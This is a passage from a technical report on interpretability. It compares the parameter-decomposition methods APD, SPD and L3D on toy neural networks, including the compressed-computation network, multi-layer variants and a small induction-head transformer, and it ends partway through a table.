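Function 1 depends only on neuron A, and function 3 depends equally on neurons A and B. If input 1 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so the neurons add 0.67 to output 1, which equals the sum of the contributions for function 1. But A also adds −0.33 to output 2 and 0.33 to output 3, which should both be 0, and the contributions for function 1 do not include this leakage.

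The total squared error is 0.33 for each of the three inputs. The naive solution for this miniature would compute two functions perfectly and ignore the third, giving errors of 0, 0 and 1, which also average 0.33. Sharing the neurons does not lower the average error here, which may explain why researchers found it notable that the larger network beat its baseline.

The measure also assigns a positive contribution to a neuron that reads an input and writes to the matching output, both with negative weights, even though the ReLU sets that neuron to zero when the input is positive. This matters less in practice, since Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained network's reading weights are mostly non-negative.

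### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues trained APD with 130 components. Components often "die" during training, which means no input activates them any more, so the extra 30 gave APD a better chance of ending up with 100 useful ones. For each function, they then took the component with the largest contributions and compared its values with the target network's.

In Braun and colleagues' plots, every function has a matching component that uses the same neurons as the target network. The components' contributions are somewhat smaller than the target network's, the same shrinkage seen in the toy model of superposition. Braun and colleagues didn't expect an exact match, because the target network's contributions can include interference from other functions, which a single component should leave out.

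The plots don't show whether a component affects the output when its function is not in use, so Braun and colleagues also ran an ablation test. It borrows from causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by disrupting the parts that should be irrelevant. On each input they removed 50 components, about half of the useful ones. In the "scrubbed" runs they kept the components for the active inputs and picked the 50 from the rest. In the "anti-scrubbed" runs the 50 included the components for the active inputs.

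They repeated this for 10,000 random choices with input 42 set to 1. The scrubbed runs changed the output only slightly, while the anti-scrubbed runs lost the ReLU part of output 42. The x part survives in both because it passes through the embedding, which was not decomposed. Across the training data, scrubbing raised the error a little and anti-scrubbing raised it a lot.

The error distributions for both scrubbed and anti-scrubbed runs had two peaks. Braun and colleagues attribute this to components that partly compute a second function. Suppose component 7 mainly computes function 7 but also computes part of function 42. When input 42 is active, a scrubbed run keeps component 42 but removes component 7 about half the time, so the error is sometimes low and sometimes high. An anti-scrubbed run removes component 42 but keeps component 7 about half the time, and the error is lower when component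 7 is kept.

APD also had the opposite fault of spreading one function over several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component on inputs with a single active feature, the error was large for a noticeable minority of the functions. They blame both faults largely on APD's fixed k. With a lower k, fewer functions were spread over several components, but more components performed two complete functions. Apollo Research's post likewise reports some mixing of mechanisms and a lot of tuning.

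So APD mostly found what its developers were looking for. Its components span both matrices, so it also divided W_out into 100 pieces that roughly match the functions.

### What SPD recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same network with SPD, which found 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one per function. When they gave the network a single input with strength 0.75, only the matching subcomponent had a high causal importance. In a plot of all 5,000 contributions (100 functions times 50 neurons), the subcomponents' contributions are close to the target network's, with less shrinkage than in APD. SPD's masks also showed no components that partly serve a second function.

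The count of 100 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because this run started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix and so had no extra ones in W_in. Deeper versions of the network started with 400 or 500 subcomponents and still ended with one per function in each input matrix.

SPD used 50 of the 100 subcomponents available in the output matrix. Many of these became important whenever any input was active, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpret all 50 as a single rank-50 mechanism consisting of the whole matrix. By their account the network has 101 mechanisms, of which 100 each read one input and one writes all the neurons' outputs back into the running sum. They found the same pattern when they inserted an identity matrix into the toy model of superposition.

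### A hundred pieces or one block

So the two methods give different results for 50,000 of the 100,000 weights. Bushnaq and colleagues had thought either answer possible, but after running SPD they concluded that APD's 100 pieces were wrong.

They think APD split the output matrix because k was poorly chosen, and the arithmetic supports this. APD kept 1.28 components per input on average. If the output matrix is one block, the network needs one component for each active input, which is 1 on average, plus the block whenever at least one input is active, which happens 63% of the time. That adds up to 1.63, so APD kept too few components for the answer that SPD later gave.

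This explains how APD could have gone wrong but isn't evidence that it did. The evidence offered is that SPD's results are cleaner, in that its masks have no components with a second function and its contributions are closer to the target network's.

The contributions of APD and SPD aren't directly comparable because they are computed with different formulas. APD's formula multiplies a component's piece of W_in by the same component's piece of W_out, while SPD's multiplies a subcomponent of W_in by the sum of all the subcomponents of W_out. If both methods recover a function's reading weights at 90% of their true size, and APD also recovers the writing weights at 90%, APD's contribution is 81% of the true value and SPD's is 90%, because SPD's formula uses the complete output matrix. Some of SPD's advantage on this measure therefore comes from treating W_out as one block, which is the point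 in dispute.

Their last reason is that the result fits a then-unpublished mathematical framework for computation in superposition. This reason is now weaker, because Bhagat and colleagues argue that the network probably does not compute in superposition.

The miniature network gives a better argument for the single block. Split its output matrix into three pieces, each of which writes to one output. With input 1 at strength 1, the first piece alone gives 0.67 on output 1, exactly as the full network does. But the full network also gives −0.33 on output 2 and 0.33 on output 3, which come from the other two pieces. Removing those pieces changes two outputs by half the size of the wanted signal. Under the rule that the network's output must stay the same under any combination of ablations, all three pieces therefore count as needed on this input, although only one function is in use. The same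 happens for the other two inputs. If the whole matrix is always needed, two rank-one pieces are enough to describe it, since it has rank two, and a penalty on the number of important pieces favours two over three. In the larger network, the choice is between 100 pieces and 50.

The dispute seems to depend on whether a decomposition has to reproduce leakage, the part of the output that lands in the wrong place. If it does, the output matrix is one block. If a good explanation may leave leakage out as noise, 100 pieces is a reasonable answer. Leakage in the trained network is probably too large to ignore. Braun and colleagues found that the noise on the other outputs comes mostly from the neurons, not from the overlaps in the embedding. SPD's results also fit this reading. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on causal importance too high, SPD split W_out into about one piece per function,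 and the reconstruction error went up.

APD's 100-piece answer also has the advantage of a shorter description. In the description-length count from the first part of this report, with α = 8, an input with one active feature would need one component with rank one in each matrix, which takes about 23 bits. SPD's answer needs a rank-one piece and a rank-50 block, which take about 421 bits. If both answers reproduced the outputs equally well, the shortest-description principle would strongly favour APD's. SPD's answer is better only because it is more accurate, so the case for it depends on how much accuracy one requires. I think Bushnaq and colleagues are probably right, given the strict rule on ablations that they and Braun and colleagues adopted, but a tester who tolerated some lost leakage could defend either answer.

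### When a newer method corrects the answer key

Braun and colleagues reported that APD had identified the ground-truth mechanisms "up to a small error" in all three of their toy models, including this one. Bushnaq and colleagues reported the same of SPD, in almost the same words, for a set of networks that also included this one. The two reports cannot both be right about the output matrix.

The first result is more worrying because, if SPD's answer is correct, the original checks passed a decomposition that was wrong about half of the weights. The contribution plots could not have caught the mistake because they show only the output that matches each input and leave out the leakage. The ablation test could have caught it, since removing half of the components also removes part of the leakage. But Braun and colleagues were checking whether the error rose a lot, so they took a modest rise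 as success.

Because Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD, the method under test, to settle the expected answer, a later method that also returns one block of rank 50 will show only that it agrees with SPD. Changing the expected answer is not wrong in itself, since a better method may well show that the original guess was wrong, and they did not invent the single block to fit their result.

The trained weights alone could provide a more independent check. A tester could keep only the part of W_out that writes to output i, switch on input i, and measure how much the network's output changes. If the change is small for most inputs, the 100-piece answer is good enough, and if it is large, the block is the better description. This requires no decomposition method, but the tester would still have to decide how large a change matters.

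Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a variant of the network with a different loss and worked out by hand how it computes its functions before proposing it as a test for APD and SPD.

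## What the compressed-computation network really computes

In June 2025, five months after the APD paper introduced the compressed-computation network, Bhagat and colleagues published a forum post arguing that the network's low loss probably doesn't come from computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. They traced the low loss to the random embedding, which changes the task in an unintended way. They presented a paper version at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. Stefan Heimersheim, who supervised the work, had helped design the network and run the original experiments on it.

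### How the embedding changes the task

Besides what the neurons add, the network's output contains the term W_U W_E x, the input that passes around them. The entry of W_U W_E in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions of inputs i and j. If the 100 directions were exactly perpendicular, W_U W_E would be the identity matrix I, and this term would be exactly x. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, and the difference ends up in the neurons' task, as Bhagat and colleagues show:

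1. Write n(x) for what the neurons add. The network's output is W_U W_E x + n(x).
2. Training pushes this output towards x + ReLU(x), so the error is W_U W_E x + n(x) − x − ReLU(x).
3. Collecting everything except n(x) gives n(x) − [ReLU(x) + (I − W_U W_E)x].

The neurons therefore have to produce

y = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_U W_E.

The mixing matrix M has a zero diagonal because every direction has length 1. Its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 1000 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

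Suppose input 1 is 0.8, input 2 is −0.5 and the rest are zero. Let directions 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.03, and let direction 3 have dot products of 0.04 with direction 1 and −0.02 with direction 2.

| Output | ReLU(x) | Mixing term | What the neurons should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | (−0.03)(−0.5) = 0.015 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 0 | (−0.03)(0.8) = −0.024 | −0.024 |
| 3 | 0 | (−0.04)(0.8) + (0.02)(−0.5) = −0.042 | −0.042 |

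Output 3 needs a correction even though input 3 is absent. A single input of strength 1 requires 99 such corrections, each small, and their squares add up to about 0.1. By comparison, the square of the ReLU label is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so mixing is a noticeable part of the task.

Bhagat and colleagues then dropped the embedding. They trained a plain network with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs on the labels ReLU(x) + Mx, and it reproduced the original results. This replacement loses nothing because the 100 embedding directions are linearly independent, so the large matrices W_in and W_out can give the neurons any input and output weights that the small network could have.

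### The loss to beat

The naive solution computes 50 of the 100 functions without error. For each of the other 50, the squared error is ReLU(x)², which is zero when the input is negative (half the time) and averages 1/3 when it is positive. The mean squared error is therefore 1/6, or 0.1667, on each of these functions and 0.0833 over all 100. These figures count only cases where the input is present. With inputs present 1% of the time, the ordinary mean squared error is a hundredth as large.

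On the same scale, the trained network reaches about 0.06. The naive solution's loss of 0.0833 assumes clean labels. If a naive network also ignored the mixing term, its loss would rise by about 0.033, to about 0.116. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out how the naive solution should adapt to the mixed labels, and kept 0.0833 as a reference line. The trained network therefore gets a lower loss on the task with the added mixing term than the naive solution gets on the clean task.

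### Taking the mixing away

Braun and colleagues supposed that the network needed the noisy embedding to train well, but that the noise did not cause the lower loss. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing only M.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beats the naive loss on sparse inputs. If it had found a way to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, it should still have beaten that loss with these clean labels.

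The embedding was not necessary. Replacing M with a matrix of independent random numbers gave a similar loss curve. Replacing it with a random symmetric matrix, where the entry for inputs i and j equals the entry for j and i, gave a curve that almost exactly matched the original. M is also symmetric, because its entries come from dot products, which don't depend on the order of the vectors.

They also trained networks at a range of noise scales σ, the standard deviation of the entries of M, from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell almost linearly as σ rose, reached its minimum near 0.03, then climbed again. The original network's σ is also about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues call this a coincidence, because Braun and colleagues chose 1000 dimensions for unrelated reasons. That seems too generous, since Braun and colleagues chose that width because the trained network then beat the naive baseline, and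 the width alone fixes σ, which is one over its square root. Their search for a width at which the network beats the baseline was therefore also a search for a noise scale at which mixing helps. A width of 100 would give σ = 0.1, far above the best value, which fits their finding that narrow embeddings did worse.

The solution that the network learned from mixed labels was good only for those labels. Bhagat and colleagues tested whether noisy labels help gradient descent find a solution that would also work on clean labels, but that training on clean labels fails to reach. They trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without mixing. The loss immediately jumped to the naive level or above.

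### Why a messier task is easier

A commenter on Bhagat and colleagues' post pointed out that this is odd, because the neurons have to correct for the noise the embedding adds as well as compute the ReLUs, yet the extra work makes the whole task easier.

For example, in a network with two inputs and one neuron, the naive solution on clean labels gives the neuron to input 1. It makes no error when input 1 is 1 and a squared error of 1 when input 2 is 1, so the average is 0.5. The neuron can instead read both inputs and add 0.5 to both outputs. Whichever input is 1, its output is then 0.5 too low and the other is 0.5 too high, so the squared error is again 0.5.

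Now let M have 0.2 in both off-diagonal places, so that the target output is (1, 0.2) for input 1 and (0.2, 1) for input 2. The shared neuron can add 0.6 to both outputs. Each output is then off by 0.4, for a total squared error of 0.32. A neuron that serves only input 1 has no error on input 1 and a squared error of 1.04 on input 2, an average of 0.52. Sharing now gives the lower error because part of what the neuron adds to the other output is correct. With −0.2 in place of 0.2, sharing would be worse than before. But a network with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and it can group inputs whose mixing entries happen to be positive.

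The same reasoning applies to the full-size network. If we give it one positive input at a time, we can write its 100 responses as the columns of a matrix. All the responses pass through 50 neurons, so this matrix has rank at most 50. It has to approximate I + M, and the smallest possible squared error is the sum of the squares of the 50 smallest singular values of I + M. For clean labels the target is I, whose singular values all equal 1, so the squared error is at least 50, or 0.5 per input. Half of the inputs are positive, and x² averages 1/3, which gives 0.0833 again. No choice of weights for 50 neurons can therefore beat the naive loss on clean labels when one input is present at a time.

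Mixing makes the singular values unequal. By the standard formulas for random matrices, those of I + M run from roughly 0.3 to 1.5 in the original network, and the 50 smallest contribute about 29 to the error instead of 50. Negative inputs now add error too, because the neurons mostly stay off and miss the mixing term. Together these give a loss of about 0.065. For symmetric random M, the same calculation gives a best noise scale of about 0.028. Bhagat and colleagues don't derive these numbers, and both are rough because the ReLU prevents the neurons from implementing every rank-50 matrix. But they are close to the measured 0.06 and 0.03, so mixing of this size is enough to account for the gain.

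The clean result is largely due to squared error. In a forum post of July 2026, Linda and Phil looked at the simpler problem of storing more on-off features than there are neurons. With one feature active at a time, giving each neuron its own feature, assigning several features to the same neuron, and spreading three features as a triangle in two dimensions all give the same squared error. They checked this in small cases but did not prove it in general. When they trained small networks with squared error, the arrangements differed every time, whereas a fourth-power loss gave a consistent pattern for one active feature.

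Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same for the compressed-computation task. They removed the connection that carries the input around the neurons, which sets M to zero. Under squared error, the network learned the naive solution. Then, following a suggestion from Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of APD and SPD, they minimised the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01, so the new loss strongly favours many small errors. The trained network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the naive solution had a loss about 28 times higher. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, including 2.5, gave this result. So the architecture can share neurons among 100 functions, but training with the original loss did not produce this solution.

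### What the trained weights contain

If the gain comes from mixing, it should be visible in the weights. By the rank argument, a good solution should keep the 50 combinations of inputs that I + M amplifies most.

Bhagat and colleagues compared these directions with the ones each neuron reads from and writes to, and found that the neurons lie mostly in the space of the top 50. They also multiplied each of the 100 directions by the product of the output and input matrices, leaving out the ReLU. About 50 kept their direction, and after that the similarity dropped sharply. The drop alone means little, because a product of rank 50 has to lose 50 directions. It is more informative that the lost directions are the ones where I + M is weakest. The singular values of M fall off smoothly, with no break at 50.

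The entries of the product also correlate strongly with those of M, apart from a constant offset on the diagonal, where the ReLU part would appear. The neurons have evidently learned much of the mixing matrix.

To test how much of the network M alone could explain, Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M without any training. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix as a product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. The non-negative factor became the input matrix, matching the mostly non-negative reading weights of the trained network. The resulting network beat the naive loss over a range of noise scales, and its loss curve had the same shape as the trained network's, but its loss was higher and its range narrower. Its weights were also less sparse, and their relation to M looked completely different. A network can therefore use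 M to beat the naive loss without computing 100 clean functions, but the factorisation describes the trained weights poorly.

Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the network. They don't know exactly how its weights depend on M, and their numerical results change with the noise scale. Lowering the rank of M raised the loss in some settings and reduced it in others. The "probably" in their title seems about right, because the evidence that the gain depends on mixing is strong, but nobody has yet fully explained how the neurons produce it.

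### A different solution for dense inputs

The results above are for sparse inputs. When each input is present more than about 20% of the time, the trained network instead gives one neuron each to about half of the functions and barely responds to the rest. It still beats the naive loss, which Bhagat and colleagues explain by an offset. ReLU(x) is never negative, so guessing a positive constant for an ignored function is better than guessing zero. The network has no bias terms, but it can imitate one by adding a little of every neuron's output to each ignored function, because the sum over many active neurons is fairly steady. Weights that they set by hand on this principle matched or beat the trained networks on clean labels. No offset helped when inputs were present 10% of the time or less.

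The two regimes also explain why Braun and colleagues suspected that sparse inputs matter less here than in computation in superposition. They had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues tested every network at many sparsity levels and found that networks trained on sparse inputs do worse on dense inputs.

### What success on this network shows

A parameter decomposition describes a network's weights, which stay the same whatever we conclude about the task. The arguments for SPD's 100 input pieces and for its single output block don't require the neurons to compute 100 clean functions, so a method can get both right on a network that doesn't compute in superposition.

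The assumed set of correct mechanisms is harder to defend. Expecting one mechanism per function made sense when the neurons' job seemed to be computing 100 ReLUs. Their actual job also includes a table of 9,900 mixing entries, each belonging to an input-output pair. Nobody knows the correct mechanisms for that job, and we can no longer read them off the list of functions.

The usual check on neuron contributions doesn't help either, because it covers only the output that matches each input, and the mixing entries all concern other outputs. A decomposition could match all 5,000 contributions and still miss everything the network learned about M.

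This also affects the dispute over the output matrix. Training on these labels taught the network some of the leakage that APD's 100 pieces leave out, and that leakage helps produce the low loss that drew attention to the network. Leaving it out is therefore harder to justify than it seemed when the labels were thought to be clean.

A commenter on the forum post announcing SPD questioned what the method had achieved here. SPD had found that the input matrix reads 100 vectors, which hardly interfere with each other in a 1000-dimensional space. The commenter argued that the interesting matrix was the output matrix, where information about 100 functions has to pass through 50 neurons, and SPD had not split it up. The commenter added that the network does not compute in superposition, and that its embedding is fixed, so training can't adjust the interference as it would in a real model.

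One of SPD's developers defended how it treats the output matrix. He replied that in a network that does compute in superposition, the best use of that matrix is often a single linear map, because reading out each result separately adds a lot of noise. If a network applies one linear map, he argued, SPD should report one. He expects SPD to split a matrix when a nonlinear step follows it and the network does different things with different inputs. He agreed that the findings about the mixing matrix make the compressed-computation network a worse test than the developers had hoped.

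The developer's reply gives a good reason why an undivided output matrix may be the right answer, but that doesn't make the test harder, and the commenter is right that the input matrix was the easy half. Anyone who knew the embedding could compute the input matrix's 100 pieces with ordinary linear algebra. SPD did not know the embedding and had to find 100 directions in 1000 dimensions from the network's behaviour, which is a fair test of the training procedure. Experiments on this network can't show whether SPD can separate functions that compete for the same neurons.

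The commenter also doubted that SPD can find more pieces than the longer side of a matrix. The developer was confident that it can, and mentioned a very preliminary result on a tiny language model, but conceded that no toy network in the paper shows it directly. The pentagon's 2-by-5 weight matrix splits into five pieces, and the input matrix here, which has a side of 1000, splits into 100.

A participant in the same discussion described a case beyond this limit. Suppose a layer of a language model recognises more known pairs of adjacent words than its input has dimensions. The input patterns for these pairs can't all be linearly independent, so linear algebra alone would not yield one piece per pair. The developer's first thought was that SPD should still find one piece of the input matrix for each pair, active only on that pair.

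## Mechanisms that span several layers, ranks or attention heads

In the toy model of superposition, every correct component is one column of one matrix, so a single rank-one piece can hold it. A mechanism in a larger network probably won't fit in one such piece, because its neurons may lie in different layers, or because copying one of many possible words may take several ranks. APD can in principle return such a mechanism as one component, whereas SPD returns rank-one pieces that somebody has to assemble. Researchers have tried APD, SPD and a related method on trained networks with larger mechanisms, and in nearly all of these networks they inferred the correct answer from the task.

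### Functions with neurons in two or three layers

Braun and colleagues divided the compressed-computation network's 50 neurons between two layers of 25 and kept the task the same. The first layer adds its output to the running sum, and the second layer takes the result as input. The trained network behaves much like the one-layer version, but its functions use neurons in both layers.

The expected answer is one component per function, containing that function's weights in both layers. This is an assumption based on the task, and the doubts about the one-layer network also apply to it.

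The argument for splitting the input matrices by function is also weaker in the two-layer network. It assumes that an absent input sends no signal to its piece of the matrix. However, the first layer leaks small amounts onto the outputs of absent inputs, and the second layer reads a sum that includes this leakage, so its piece for an absent input can receive a small signal. One piece per function is still a good approximation if the leakage is small, but it is no longer exact.

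Braun and colleagues gave APD 200 components and expected half to die. For each function, they found a component that uses the same neurons as the target network in both layers. Removing 50 components unrelated to the current input again changed the output only slightly. But more components served two functions than in the one-layer network, and APD again split some functions among several components. As before, lowering k from 1.28 to 1 reduced the splitting but increased the number of components that served two functions.

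Forcing every component to have rank one in each weight matrix nearly solved both problems. A component then cannot hold two complete functions, because two functions need rank two, and Braun and colleagues report that the splitting almost disappeared even at k = 1.28. But the constraint assumes part of the expected answer. It also means that no single component can hold the rank-50 output block that SPD later found in the one-layer network. If that block is correct, the constraint brought APD closer to an answer that is wrong for half of the weights.

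Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same two-layer network with SPD. SPD found 100 subcomponents in each of the two input matrices, one per function. Each output matrix has 25 columns, so 25 rank-one subcomponents are enough to describe it. All 50 subcomponents from the two output matrices become important whenever any input is present.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also tests SPD on a network with three layers of 17 neurons and 102 inputs, which keeps the ratio of two functions per neuron. SPD found one subcomponent per function in each input matrix and a block of rank 51 across the three output matrices. The paper reports that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was too sensitive to its settings. SPD's own results on the deeper networks vary with the random seed.

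For the two-layer network, the neuron contributions of SPD's subcomponents are systematically a little larger than those of the target network. This doesn't happen for the one-layer and three-layer networks. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest that their settings may have been poor. Since the subcomponents have to add up to the target network's weights, an oversized subcomponent needs others that partly cancel it. Some functions may therefore depend slightly on subcomponents that should be inactive.

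The contribution check also covers less of a two-layer network than of a one-layer network, because it counts only each neuron's direct input from the embedding. It omits the second-layer neurons' input from the first-layer neurons, and those connections are the only difference between two layers of 25 neurons and one layer of 50. A decomposition could therefore match every contribution and still get those connections wrong.

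### Whether one component really spans the layers

Bushnaq and colleagues count the 50 output pieces as one component that spans both layers, and take this to show that SPD can identify mechanisms across layers. SPD returned 250 rank-one pieces, each in a single matrix. The argument for joining pieces is that some of them always become important together.

For the input matrices, becoming important on the same inputs is good evidence that pieces in different layers serve the same function. For example, two pieces that both become important when input 42 is present, and for none of the other 99 inputs, very likely serve the same function.

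The evidence is weaker for the output matrices, because the network needs both of them on every nonempty input. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two blocks of rank 25 have a description length of 2 × 10 + 50 × 8 = 420 bits when separate and 410 bits when merged. Merging saves only about 2%, and it would also shorten the description for any two matrices that the network always needs, even unrelated ones.

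This task does not require the layers to work in sequence. Each function needs one ReLU, and a neuron in either layer can supply part of it. A method that succeeds here has found functions computed in parallel by neurons in different layers, which is easier than finding a computation in which the second step uses the result of the first.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that APD's simplicity loss and SPD's importance loss also favour mechanisms confined to one layer. SPD's loss, for instance, counts one important subcomponent if a function's input weights lie in one layer and two if they lie in two layers. The target network's weights are fixed, so the penalty cannot move a function into a single layer, but it is larger for describing a function that spans layers than for describing an equally simple one that doesn't.

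### Local loss landscape decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced L3D, a method that decomposes gradients instead of weights, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They published it between APD and SPD and tested it on four toy networks, one designed to have mechanisms of rank five.

L3D looks for directions in parameter space, which its developers call subnetworks. For a given input, changing the weights along a few of these directions should alter the output, and changing them along the others should have little effect. Training repeats four steps.

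1. Draw an input, and draw a second input at random from the same data. The network's output on the second input serves as a reference.
2. Measure the distance between the two outputs, and compute the rate at which it changes as each weight changes. This gives a gradient with one entry per weight.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix to get one number per subnetwork. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers in the batch and set the others to zero.
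4. Multiply the remaining numbers by a second learned matrix, whose columns are the subnetworks, to get an approximation of the gradient. Adjust both matrices to bring the approximation closer to the true gradient.

A network with two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 3. With a reference output of 1, the squared distance is 4 and its gradient with respect to the weights is (4, 0). If x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and the reference is 3, the gradient is (0, −4). If both inputs are 1 and the reference is 0, the gradient is (8, 8). Two directions, one for each weight, reconstruct all three gradients, and inputs with one feature need only one of them.

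In this example, the choice of reference changes the gradient's size and sign but not the line along which it points. Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output as the reference, which would favour subnetworks that push outputs towards extreme values, or the mean output, which the network might never produce.

A subnetwork is thus a direction in which to change the weights, not a share of them, and the subnetworks don't have to add up to the network. Their lengths and signs have no meaning, so a test can only compare their directions with the expected ones.

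| Network | Expected answer | Subnetworks allowed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5, one per feature | 5 of rank 1 | 19% |
| Linear combinations of 10 inputs through 5 hidden numbers | 10, one per input | 10 of rank 1 | 6.4% |
| Linear combinations of 30 inputs in groups of five | 6 of rank 5, one per group | 8, with several ranks tried | almost as low at rank 1 as at rank 5 |
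| Squares of 5 inputs through 4 hidden layers | 5, one per input, rank unknown | 5 of rank 2 | 32% |

The error is the length of the difference between the true and reconstructed gradients, divided by the length of the true gradient. An error of 19% leaves about 4% of the gradient's squared length unexplained.

In the toy model of superposition, the directions of the five subnetworks were almost parallel to the network's feature directions. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between features that are present together, which they expected to be smaller in higher dimensions.

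Chrisman and colleagues designed the 10-input network so that its mechanisms would share weights. It has the same architecture, but it learns to output Ax, where A is a table of random coefficients between 0 and 3. The weights from the hidden layer to each output therefore carry information about all 10 inputs. L3D found one subnetwork for each input. Chrisman and colleagues used each subnetwork to calculate its input's coefficients, up to scale, and compared them with A. A straight-line fit explained 92% of the variation (r² = 0.92).

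A perfect score may have been impossible, because the network passes its 10 inputs through 5 hidden numbers and so can only approximate A, a random 10 × 10 matrix. By the standard formulas for random matrices, the best rank-5 approximation has an r² of roughly 0.9 with A. Most of the missing 8% is therefore probably the network's own error, which a correct decomposition should reproduce.

The expected answer for this network resembles one that Bushnaq and Sharkey, as developers of SPD, rejected a few months later for the output matrix of the compressed-computation network. In both networks, every input uses the matrix that writes the outputs. L3D divides this matrix by input, as APD did. This is compatible with SPD's answer because L3D looks for weight changes that would alter the response to one input, which differ from input to input, while SPD looks for parts of the existing weights that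 the network can do without.

### A test of higher rank that rank one almost passes

The network with 30 inputs tests whether L3D can recover mechanisms with rank greater than one. Its inputs come in groups of five that are always present or absent together, though their strengths vary. All the weights for a group should therefore form one mechanism, which needs rank five to treat the five inputs differently. Chrisman and colleagues assume this answer based on how they generated the data.

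The L3D experiment allowed eight subnetworks. With only six, training often got stuck at a higher error. In the run shown, which used subnetworks of rank three, six learned one group each and two were never used. L3D therefore found the correct grouping, but rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five subnetworks.

A likely explanation is that the gradient for a weight matrix on a single input has rank one, because it is the outer product of the layer's input and a vector of error signals. L3D multiplies each subnetwork by one number per input, so it can scale a rank-five subnetwork but cannot adapt its shape to the strengths of the five inputs. It does best with a fixed direction close to the average gradient. Since the strengths all lie between 0 and 1, one direction that weights the five inputs equally accounts for 80% of their squared length. The other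 four ranks add little, so one can't tell from the reconstruction error whether the mechanism has rank one or rank five.

SPD's requirements are stricter because its subcomponents must add up to the weights. Five columns that point in different directions would need five rank-one subcomponents, and SPD would have to show that all five become important together. It has shown this kind of grouping most clearly for the identity matrix inserted into the toy model of superposition.

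The last of the four networks computes the squares of its inputs through four hidden layers of 10 neurons each. It is the only one that computes a function through several nonlinear steps in a row. Chrisman and colleagues expected one subnetwork per input but had no basis for predicting its rank. L3D found a separate path through the network for each input, with an error of 32%.

They attribute much of this error to their rule of keeping 10% of the numbers, which with five subnetworks allows an average of only half a subnetwork per input. However, only a quarter of a feature is present per input on average, so the rule may not fully explain the error. The gradient of a curved function also changes direction as the strength of the input changes, and one fixed direction can't match all of these directions.

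With 10 or 15 subnetworks, the error fell and a few subnetworks went unused. Each of the others still served a single input, so several must have shared an input. A researcher who didn't know that the network computes five functions could not have inferred that number from the result. L3D allows this splitting because its subnetworks don't have to add up to the network's weights.

Chrisman and colleagues also changed the weights along each subnetwork to see which outputs changed. In the toy model of superposition, a large enough change switched off the matching feature. In the squares network, the matching output changed much more than the others, although very large changes began to affect those too. This supports the directions that L3D found, but the method still depends on gradients at a single point in parameter space. Chrisman and colleagues list this as a basic difficulty, along with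 the question of whether a circuit that every output uses should count as a circuit.

### A two-step circuit in a small transformer

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Each attention layer has one or more heads. At every position, a head multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how strongly the first position attends to the second. A softmax turns these dot products into shares that add up to 1, and the head adds the values, weighted by their shares, to the vector at the attending position.

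An induction head uses attention to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". This takes two layers. According to *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025), the attention pattern of the second-layer head depends on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token (a word or part of a word). The first-layer head records at the position of "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the second-layer head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "Lovelace".

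In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith trained a small transformer on such a task and decomposed it with an extended version of SPD. The VPD paper, by Bushnaq and colleagues, evidently cites this result as a case in which parameter decomposition identified induction heads.

The transformer has two layers, each with one attention head and no MLP, and its vectors have 16 entries. Each training sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special token s appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the network has to predict the token m that followed the first s.

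Christensen and Riggs Smith argue that the task forces the network to work in two steps. First, the position of m attends to the first s and records that it follows an s. Then the last position attends to m and copies it. They therefore assume this mechanism based on the task, although the training loss also fell in the sudden steps they expected when an induction head forms.

Another two-step solution could be for the last position to attend to the first s, copy its position number, and then attend to the position after it. The network probably can't do this, because its Shortformer scheme adds position information to queries and keys but not to values. The argument for the expected circuit therefore depends on this design choice as well as on the task.

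SPD had to be changed to handle sequences. In the original version, a subcomponent's causal importance depends only on the number it reads at one position. The value matrix receives identical vectors from the first and last s, so both would get the same importance, although only the first s matters in the first layer. Christensen and Riggs Smith added a small attention network that also takes the other positions into account when predicting importance.

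Each weight matrix had 100 subcomponents. The table shows how many were important on average at each position, and how many were important at least once.

| Matrix | First s | m | Last s | Other positions | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
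| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

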